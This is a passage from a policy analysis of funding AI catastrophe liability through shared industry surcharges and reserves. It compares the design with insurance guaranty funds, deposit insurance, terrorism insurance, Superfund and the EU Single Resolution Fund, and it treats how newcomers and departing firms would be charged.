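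The fear of bankruptcy can also change how careful a firm is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. The owners may take more care than is efficient if accidents are the main threat to the firm, but if the main threat is poor profits, they reduce care by more than the judgment-proof problem alone would cause.

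This is a problem for recoupment, because the surcharge reduces the surviving firms' profits and might lead them to cut back on safety just after a catastrophe. The article cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low operating margins. But firms short of money may cut safety for several reasons, so these studies don't confirm the model in particular.

### Whether developers would police each other

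If C failed after a catastrophe and its rivals divided the bill by revenue, A would owe $33.3 billion and B would owe $16.7 billion. C's precaution is therefore worth $33.3 million a year to A and $16.7 million to B. A could profitably pay the precaution's whole $20 million cost itself, or press C to pay it. This is Friedman's main argument for making developers share liability, and it has four premises.

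Developers need to be able to tell how safe their rivals are. Friedman relies on their technical knowledge, which probably lets them judge a model a rival has released. It helps less with unreleased models and internal security, which rivals have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Developers could agree to outside audits, but then the auditors would do much of the monitoring.

They also need some way to change what a rival does. The safety tools that Friedman wants them to share include software that detects and restrains dangerous behavior in AI systems. A developer can't easily profit from such a tool, because others can copy it once it is public. Shared liability would give the developer a reason to share it anyway. But if C declines the tool, A has little power to make C use it.

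A mutual would give A more power, since the mutual could set conditions for cover. Many of the largest American law firms own mutuals together, although they compete and could buy commercial insurance. Friedman imagines AI developers doing the same, with basic cover for members that meet minimum standards and more for those that do better. Trout and colleagues point to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual they consider critical to the nuclear industry's self-regulation. But a mutual's usual threat is to expel a reckless member, and expelling C would not free A and B from paying for C's disasters. The threat would work only if the law barred developers from operating without membership.

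Cooperation between competitors also has to be legal. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would be legal under the rule of reason, by which American courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. To remove doubt, the law creating the scheme could include an antitrust exemption. The exemption would need careful limits, because an agreement among three developers to delay new models might reduce risk but also raise prices.

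The last premise is that developers expect to pay, which they won't if courts seldom hold them liable or the government seems likely to forgive the debt.

Even if all four premises hold, each developer would prefer that another paid for C's precaution. If the precaution costs $20 million, A may pay for it while B gets its benefit of $16.7 million free. If it costs $40 million, neither A nor B would pay for it alone, although together they would save $50 million. Two companies can probably reach a deal, but twenty equal rivals, each saving only $2.5 million, would find it much harder. The small number of frontier developers therefore supports Friedman's argument. It also gives C some bargaining power, since a developer that looks careless may attract offers to pay for its safety work.

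The opposite worry is that C will take less care because others would pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main reply is that C must exhaust its own money first. If the law made rivals pay sooner, it could also deny C government grants and legal safe harbors. Friedman adds that ordinary liability law already has this moral hazard, because a firm can't pay damages beyond what it owns (the judgment-proof problem). Moving those unpaid damages from victims to rivals at least puts the cost on companies that might be able to prevent the disaster.

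That reply is reasonable, but Friedman goes further and suggests that moral hazard could be useful, because developers have more reason to police their rivals when they expect them to be more reckless. That may be true, but it doesn't make developers any more able to police each other.

### Evidence from guaranty funds

Friedman modeled the proposal on state guaranty funds. *The Moral Hazard of Insuring the Insurers* (Bohn and Hall, 1999) explains that these funds charge each surviving insurer according to its share of premiums, regardless of how risky it is. The guarantee gives customers less reason to avoid a weak insurer, so an insurer close to failing can raise cash by selling many new policies whose claims come due later.

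Bohn and Hall looked for this behavior at 135 property and casualty insurers that failed between 1987 and 1995. More than 35% had increased their total premiums by over half, after inflation, in the two years before they failed. Growth that fast was less than half as common among 540 solvent insurers of similar size. The 47 fast-growing insurers that failed also moved into insurance whose claims take years to arrive, raising it from 31% of their business to 70%. The slower-growing insurers that failed hardly changed their mix. Bohn and Hall acknowledge that this doesn't prove the funds caused the growth, since a desperate company might try to raise cash even without them.

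Other studies compared insurers with and without the guarantees. *Guaranty Funds and Risktaking* (Mayers, Lee and Smith) found that insurers' investments became riskier after states passed guaranty laws, but the increase was significant only at insurers owned by shareholders. *Market Discipline and Guaranty Funds in Life Insurance* (Grace, Kamiya and colleagues) examined life insurance as 16 states introduced funds, and found that sales responded somewhat less to changes in insurers' financial ratings, mostly at insurers with low ratings.

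The most recent evidence is weaker still. Deng, Leverty and colleagues (2025), in *Market discipline and government guarantees*, compared business that state guarantees cover with business they don't. The guarantees had little overall effect on how an insurer's financing responded to its risk, except at the important A− rating, where a downgrade slowed growth in uncovered business relative to covered business. In an earlier version of this work, Deng's dissertation, *Essays on Insurance Markets and Regulation*, the gap was as large as 15% for insurers rated A− and 10% for those rated lower. Guarantees seem to encourage risk-taking mainly at insurers that are already weak.

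Much of this would work differently for AI. Insurance customers choose their insurer, and a fund lets them stop worrying about its solvency. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer that harmed them, so compensating them would remove little pressure on developers. A developer's lenders and investors are more like insurance customers, and they may demand less caution if they expect a rescue. A struggling start-up that bets everything on one risky model would also resemble the insurers in Bohn and Hall's study.

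The funds are more useful as a test of whether firms police each other. Surviving insurers pay for failed ones and have representatives on the funds' boards. Rivals could have seen premium growth in the annual statements that insurers file, yet 47 insurers' premiums grew by more than half before they failed.

One possible reason is that the surviving insurers had little to lose. Most states cap an insurer's annual payment at 2% of its premiums, and many let it recover part of that from customers or through tax credits. State regulators also handle supervision, and the funds step in only after a failure. Three developers facing a $50 billion bill would have far more reason to watch each other. But they would need powers that guaranty funds lack, and a cap or tax deduction that protected them from ruin would also give them less reason to use those powers.

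Bohn and Hall found some sign that official supervision helped. Among the failed insurers, 10% more state examiners per company was associated with a 2% lower probability of fast growth. They call the effect modest, but the estimate may be too low because states with riskier insurers may hire more examiners.

### Evidence from deposit insurance

Flat-rate deposit insurance is the best-known example of what can go wrong when a charge ignores risk. Because the government guaranteed their deposits, depositors had no reason to avoid reckless American savings and loan associations. These associations could attract large deposits by offering slightly higher interest and then make risky loans. Bohn and Hall put the cost to taxpayers at about $150 billion, and report that deposit insurance is widely believed to have been the main cause of the losses, though other factors contributed. *The Impact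 of Introducing Insurance Guaranty Schemes on Pricing and Capital Structure* reaches a related theoretical result, that insurers in a competitive market reduce their capital toward the legal minimum when charges depend on how much business they do.

American banks now pay deposit insurance premiums set by formulas that combine several measures of risk. It is hard to tell how much safer this has made them, because supervision and capital rules affect the same behavior. Large banks have still failed under risk-based premiums. *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* notes that the three regional banks that failed in 2023 together had more assets, adjusted for inflation, than the 25 banks that failed in 2008. The banks might have taken even more risk under a flat charge, so the failures don't show that pricing by risk is useless.

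Officials can check a formula for setting banks' premiums against many past bank failures. They couldn't check a formula for AI developers this way, because there are only a handful of developers and there have been no catastrophes. They could still charge developers less for taking specific precautions, such as storing a model's weights securely, without claiming to know the exact chance of disaster. These discounts would reward only the listed precautions.

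### Evidence from terrorism insurance

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues both cite *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011) as evidence that TRIA created moral hazard. The study compares terrorism cover in the United States, which the government reinsures for free, with ordinary property cover there, which it doesn't. Insurers were much less diversified in terrorism cover, which the study calls "tentative evidence for moral hazard." *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* incorrectly describes the study as comparing TRIA with similar programs in other countries.

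*Corporate Demand for Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther, 2010), an earlier paper, shows how such a comparison works. It used 441 contracts that 15 insurers sold to large American companies in 2007. A careful insurer should charge more for a policy that concentrates a lot of its risk in one client. Insurers did this for property cover, where the price rose by about 4% when a policy's limit rose by an amount equal to 10% of the insurer's total premiums. The paper found no clear effect for terrorism cover.

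That difference is weak evidence. The estimate for terrorism was so imprecise that chance could explain the gap, on a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. The paper offers another explanation, that TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and so leaves them less freedom to spread their risks.

Neither paper measured whether businesses did less to protect themselves from attacks. For AI, they suggest at most that insurers covering developers beneath a free public layer might track less closely how much they could lose from one model. That would matter if the state relied on those insurers to make developers safer.

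The 2010 paper also weakens a common argument for keeping the government's cover free. It estimates that large companies would buy only 2.4% less terrorism cover if the price rose 10%. GAO assumed a 6.3% fall in its simulations, which covered commercial insurance generally.

### If firms expect forgiveness

A charge that comes due after a loss encourages care only to the extent that firms expect the government to collect it, whether or not it eventually does. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that the government would waive the surcharge. The precaution at A then saves A $15 million a year instead of $30 million, so A no longer spends $20 million on it. A's gain from the precaution at C also falls, from $33.3 million to $16.7 million, so A stops paying for C's safety too.

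Trout and colleagues call moral hazard that comes from expecting a government rescue "charity hazard". Shared liability may make it worse. A government might let one failed developer close, but if the bill threatened all the others, it would have to choose between recovering its money and preserving the industry. A and B would know this before the catastrophe. They could also make the government more likely to forgive the bill by becoming indispensable to hospitals, banks or the military.

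Spreading repayment over more years would make collection more believable, because the yearly bill would be smaller. Requiring developers to set aside assets in advance would help too, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that such a requirement can push a struggling firm closer to failure. A yearly premium based on risk depends less on believable collection later, because even a developer that is certain of a rescue would save money this year by being safer.

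The nuclear scheme is a partial precedent. According to the same article, concern about charity hazard led the United States to phase out the government's indemnity for nuclear plants and make the industry carry more of the risk collectively. But the industry's retrospective premiums give operators a reason to be careful only if they expect the government to collect them.

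## What happens when firms enter or leave

A surcharge that runs for ten years will outlast some of the firms that pay it, and new firms will start up while the state is still collecting it. Suppose firm A causes a $50 billion loss in year 5 and fails. At the start of year 6, firm D, which did not exist when the loss happened, enters the market with $10 billion of revenue and 2 units of training compute a year, the same as firm C. Friedman's proposal would make A's competitors pay what A can't, but it has no rule for newcomers.

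Because no AI fund exists, the evidence on how such a rule would work comes from calculations using the example and from schemes for terrorism, bank failures, insolvent insurers and pollution.

### A debt older than the firm

The state wants to collect $5 billion a year for ten years, without interest. Each firm's yearly bill depends on the assessment base and on whether the law counts D.

| How the state divides the bill | B | C | D |
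|---|---|---|---|
| Current revenue, before D enters | $3.75 billion | $1.25 billion | |
| Current revenue, after D enters | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Current compute, before D enters | $3.33 billion | $1.67 billion | |
| Current compute, after D enters | $2.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Revenue on the date of the loss | $3.75 billion | $1.25 billion | Nothing |

When D enters the market, the revenue surcharge falls from 12.5% to 10%. Over ten years D would pay $10 billion for an accident it could not have prevented, and the payment would not make anyone more careful.

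It might also keep D out. If D expects a profit of $800 million a year before the surcharge and can't raise its prices, a $1 billion bill would stop it from opening, and B and C would keep paying 12.5%. At half the normal rate, D would owe about $560 million and still make a profit, while B and C would pay 11.1%. A discount for newcomers can therefore lower the older firms' bills, though they may lose customers to D.

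The last row of the table freezes each firm's share on the date of the loss. This is fairer to D, but A had 60% of the revenue on that date, so the law must move A's share to B and C or the state will collect only $2 billion a year. Frozen shares also don't adjust when revenue later shifts between firms. If D takes $10 billion of sales from B, B still owes $3.75 billion a year, now 19% of its revenue, while D, which owes nothing, undercuts it. If B then fails, the state loses three-quarters of the annual payments.

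American insurance law differs on whether new firms must pay for failures that happened before they entered the market. State regulators' model law for property and casualty guaranty funds divides the cost of a failed insurer in proportion to each company's premiums in the year before the assessment, so a company that opened after the failure can owe money for it. The model law for life and health insurance uses premiums from the three years before the insolvency, so companies that opened afterward owe nothing. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) follows the first approach, since the US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) rules don't exempt customers of new insurers from the surcharge.

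Superfund, the American program for cleaning up toxic waste sites, is harsher. Companies can owe money for dumping that was legal at the time, and the current owner of a site can be liable for an earlier owner's waste unless it investigated before buying and meets other conditions. The program also taxes crude oil and petroleum products, at 18 cents a barrel in 2026. KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) notes that the Superfund tax has no expiry date. An oil company founded this year therefore helps pay to clean up waste that other companies dumped decades ago.

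Liability that follows the site would help prevent one abuse of frozen shares. A's managers could buy its models and chips from the bankruptcy court and open D, which would be A's old business without its debt. The law could attach the debt to those assets, but buyers would then offer less for them and A's other creditors would lose money. If the debt exceeded the assets' value, nobody would buy them, and someone would still have to guard the model weights.

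### A reserve the newcomer did not pay for

Now suppose there is no loss. A, B and C together pay $0.5 billion a year for five years and build a reserve of $2.5 billion, or 2.5% of their yearly revenue. D enters in year 6 and benefits from a reserve to which it has contributed nothing. An entry fee of $250 million would keep the reserve at 2.5% of the industry's revenue. The fee also equals five years of a 0.5% levy on D's present revenue, although D would have owed nothing on its actual revenue in those years.

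If $0.5 billion was a fair premium, D doesn't owe this money, because the other firms paid for five years of cover and received it. Similarly, a new customer of a fire insurer doesn't owe existing customers for the premiums they paid in years without a fire. The argument for an entry fee is much stronger if the state stops charging once the reserve is full, because the first firms then pay for protection that later firms get free.

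Europe's Single Resolution Fund helps pay for winding down or rescuing failing banks in 21 countries. Its target size is 1% of the deposits that national schemes guarantee. The Single Resolution Board, which runs it, reported that the fund had reached €78 billion at the end of 2023, after eight years of contributions. Regular collection then stopped. The fund had grown to more than €81 billion by the end of 2025, and the Board said that banks would probably owe nothing for a third year in a row. A bank that opened in 2024 has therefore made no regular contribution to a fund that its older competitors filled.

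New banks owed nothing for earlier years, even while the fund was filling up. Under Article 12 of the contribution rules, *New supervised institutions or change of status*, a bank pays only for the full months it was supervised. A bank supervised for four full months would pay a third of a year's contribution, and officials calculate the amount the following year.

Countries that join late get stricter terms. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement on the transfer and mutualisation of contributions* (2014) requires a new member to contribute as much as if it had belonged from the start. It also exempts the newcomer and existing members from paying for each other's earlier bank failures. On those terms, D would pay $250 million toward the reserve and nothing toward the loss in year 5.

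One new bank hardly changes what the fund might have to cover, but a new country adds its whole banking system. D is more like a new country, since it adds a tenth to the industry's revenue as soon as it enters. An entry fee therefore makes more sense for an industry of three firms than for one with thousands.

Several times, new companies have been able to enter the American oil market without paying into the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, because the tax that supports it had lapsed. The fund pays to clean up spills and compensate victims, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Its main source of money has been a tax on each barrel of oil. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the tax began in 1990, lapsed from 1995 until 2006 and lapsed again in 2019. The IRS confirmed that the latest version, at 9 cents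 a barrel, stopped applying after December 31, 2025. A company that imported a million barrels that month owed $90,000 in tax for the fund, while a newcomer importing the same amount in January 2026 owed none.

The fund can operate without the tax for now. It held $9.6 billion in September 2024, and its interest has recently exceeded its spending. But it can pay no more than $1.5 billion for any one spill, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster cost about $67 billion. The fund survived because BP and the other companies responsible could pay. The Congressional Research Service points out that a similar spill by other companies could have a different outcome.

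The two funds also resume charging differently. The Single Resolution Board's *2026 SRF contributions cycle* explains that the Board checks the balance every year and can collect again if it falls below the target. The Board also gathers data from banks each year in case it has to collect. The oil tax resumes only if Congress passes a law, which once took more than ten years. An AI fund that stopped charging at a target would need to be able to resume without a new law, as the European fund can, because developers would oppose such a law just when the reserve had run out.

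### Rules for newcomers and leavers

There are six main ways to deal with firms that come and go, and a scheme could combine several of them:

- An entry fee is a one-time payment toward a reserve that earlier firms built.
- Frozen shares divide a loss among the firms that existed when it happened.
- A charge on current activity bills whoever is in the market now.
- A minimum contribution is a fixed sum that every member pays, whatever its size.
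- A small-firm threshold exempts firms below a certain revenue or amount of compute.
- An exit charge collects what a firm still owes when it leaves.

| Rule | Newcomer with large training costs and no sales | Open-weight developer | Foreign supplier | Firm that merges, splits or moves abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Pays with investors' money | Pays little if the fee depends on revenue | Pays if the fee is a condition of selling in the country | Could avoid the fee by buying an existing member |
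| Frozen shares | Owes nothing for earlier losses | Owes little if the shares depend on past revenue | Owes nothing if it arrived after the loss | Keeps its old debt if the law binds successors |
| Charge on current activity | Owes nothing on revenue, but the full charge on compute | Owes little on revenue, and nothing on compute once it stops training | Owes a levy on local sales, but may escape a charge on training | Owes the same at a flat rate after a merger or split. A move ends any charge that depends on where the firm is based |
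| Minimum contribution | Pays before its first sale | Pays even if it earns nothing | Pays as much as a local firm | Pays once after a merger and twice after a split |
| Small-firm threshold | Exempt if the threshold is revenue | Usually exempt if the threshold is revenue | Exempt while its local sales are small | Could split to stay below the line |
| Exit charge | Probably can't pay if it fails | Could owe money for models that people still use | Pays only if the state can reach its assets | Owes its remaining debt when it moves |

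A foreign supplier that arrives after the loss does best under frozen shares. It can compete with B and C without carrying their debt, and they would certainly complain. But if most newcomers are foreign, their governments may treat an entry fee as a tariff.

Suppose D has trained a model with its 2 units of compute but sold nothing yet. It would owe nothing under a revenue levy and $100 million under the ordinary compute charge of $50 million per unit. That is a lot for a company with no income, but its investors have already paid for the chips. After A's loss, the compute surcharge is $625 million per unit, so D would owe $1.25 billion. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, 2 units of training cost about $280 million, less than a quarter of the surcharge. D could cut the surcharge to $714 million by halving its training. Some people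 would count the reduced training as a benefit, but D would fall further behind B and C.

The state could let D pay part of the bill later. The Single Resolution Fund did this through payment commitments, in which a bank promised part of its contribution and deposited collateral. This would help an AI company only if it had collateral the state would accept. Chips lose value quickly, and a government is unlikely to want to seize and sell a dangerous model.

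Open-weight developers, which give their models away, could create a gap in an AI fund like one in the oil fund. In 2011 the IRS decided that the tax that finances the oil fund did not apply to crude oil from oil sands, but the fund still pays to clean up spills of that oil. The Congressional Research Service notes that this does little harm to the fund unless the company responsible can't repay it. An open-weight developer with little revenue probably couldn't repay a large loss, so the gap would matter more in an AI fund.

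Suppose a published model creates $100 million of expected loss in its first year, and the amount halves each year after that, for a total of $200 million. If its developer pays for one year and then closes, the other $100 million goes unpaid. An exit charge is unlikely to recover it, because a closing company probably won't have the money. The state would be more likely to collect a fee for the model's whole life if it were due on the day of release.

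### Measuring a firm with no past

Schemes that measure a company by its previous year's business need a special rule for new companies. TRIA's deductible is normally 20% of the previous year's premiums, so a new insurer's would be zero. For new insurers, US Treasury rules instead use the current year's premiums, scaled up to a full year. An insurer that opens in July and collects $50 million in premiums by December is treated as if it had collected $100 million, so its deductible is $20 million.

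That would work for AI revenue, which comes in fairly steadily, but not for training compute. If D did its only training run of the year in its first three months, scaling up to a full year would turn 2 units of compute into 8.

European bank contributions normally depend on accounts from two years earlier. The European Banking Authority's *Annual contribution of institutions newly supervised* gives the European Commission's unofficial advice that officials can estimate missing figures, for instance from the budget in a new bank's license application. An AI regulator could likewise estimate a new company's bill from its training plans and correct it afterward. The company would have a reason to understate those plans, so the correction should include interest.

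### When a firm leaves

After D enters, the revenue surcharge is 10%. If the law charges only companies based in the country and B moves abroad, C and D must pay $5 billion from $20 billion of revenue, and the rate rises to 25%. They would then have a strong reason to follow B. A levy on domestic sales avoids this.

Frozen shares don't depend on where B is, but the state still has to collect the money. B's share of the $50 billion is $37.5 billion. If it leaves after three yearly payments, it still owes $26.25 billion, or about $22.5 billion as a single payment if the state discounts future payments at 4% a year. Few companies could pay that at once. The state would probably have to let B keep paying in installments and threaten to exclude its products if it stopped, as New York can under the RAISE Act.

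Collecting from a firm that leaves is easier when the state already holds the money. A French subsidiary of BNP Paribas gave up its banking license in March 2021. It had paid 85% of its contributions to the Single Resolution Fund in cash and covered the rest with payment commitments backed by collateral, and it asked for the collateral back. The Single Resolution Board refused to return it until the company paid the promised amount. The EU General Court reasoned that a bank that leaves still owes its full contribution for the years it belonged (*Judgment of the General Court (Seventh Chamber) of 25 October 2023*, 2023). The EU's highest court dismissed the company's appeal in November 2025, according to MLex's *BNP Paribas loses EU court challenge over Single Resolution Fund payment* (2025).

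This was a debt for past years, but it had the effect of an exit charge, and it worked because the Board had the collateral. Countries can get more back. Under the Council of the European Union agreement, a country outside the euro that ends its close cooperation with the European Central Bank can recover some of its contributions, though it stays liable for the costs of failures that occurred while it belonged. Such refunds would be dangerous in an AI fund. If A could withdraw its $1.5 billion after five years, it would remove 60% of the reserve.

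Mergers and splits cause trouble mainly where a rule has a fixed amount or a threshold. Under an exemption for firms with less than $500 million of revenue, a company with $900 million could split in half and pay nothing. TRIA counts companies under common control together, and US Treasury rules treat ownership of 25% of any class of voting shares as control. New York's law also counts affiliates. Neither rule would cover a real separation into companies with different owners, but few founders would give up half a business to avoid a 0.5% levy, though more would do so to avoid a 10% surcharge.

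### Whether the charges protect incumbents

Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies can absorb its costs and newcomers can't. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that liability would raise barriers to entry, but notes that other scholars expect the industry to tend toward monopoly anyway. A tendency toward monopoly is a poor reason to add another barrier. New firms also help the fund, because a debt shared among more firms is more likely to be repaid if one of them fails.

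How far a charge protects incumbents depends on its design. A 0.5% levy takes the same share of revenue from D as from A. A minimum contribution of $20 million takes 0.03% of A's revenue and 0.2% of C's, but 10% of a start-up's $200 million in funding. Frozen shares favor the newcomer instead. The complaint that charges protect incumbents is therefore fair for entry fees, minimum contributions and compute surcharges after a loss, but much weaker for a small levy on sales.

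The opposite complaint is that exemptions leave out the newcomers most likely to cause a disaster. Friedman warns that a rule based on a fixed number of parameters could soon miss smaller models with dangerous abilities. Companies that underestimate the danger may also be the most eager to enter. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* calls this a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. It proposes compulsory insurance, which replaces an uncertain future cost with a definite premium that even optimists have to pay now. A surcharge imposed after a loss would do little to deter a founder who is sure no loss will happen.

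Evidence from 2026 on training costs supports this worry. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and at the assumed $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. If efficiency improves sixfold in a year, the same capability would then cost about $23 million. Many start-ups could raise that much, and an exemption below 10²⁶ operations would let them enter without paying.

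The final training run is only part of the cost. Anthropic's quarterly bill of almost $10 billion also covers experiments and serving customers, and the company has data and methods that a newcomer may lack. So $140 million is closer to a minimum than a typical budget for a company that trains from scratch. Companies that fine-tune another developer's published weights can spend far less.

An ordinary compute charge of $50 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations adds more than a third to the cost of the run. That is a real burden for a start-up but trivial for Anthropic. Exempting the start-up from payment would remove the burden, but it could still have to register, report its training and accept inspections. Those duties would also cost money, though probably much less than $50 million.

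Small banks generally pay a flat amount into the Single Resolution Fund instead of going through the full risk calculation. But the Single Resolution Board's *Decision of the executive session of the SRB of 24 April 2024* (2024) has a separate category for small institutions whose risk is out of proportion to their size. An AI fund could similarly charge most newcomers a low flat amount, and charge the full amount to any whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities. Regulators would have to run that test before the model's release, when the company has no revenue and may have used very little compute.
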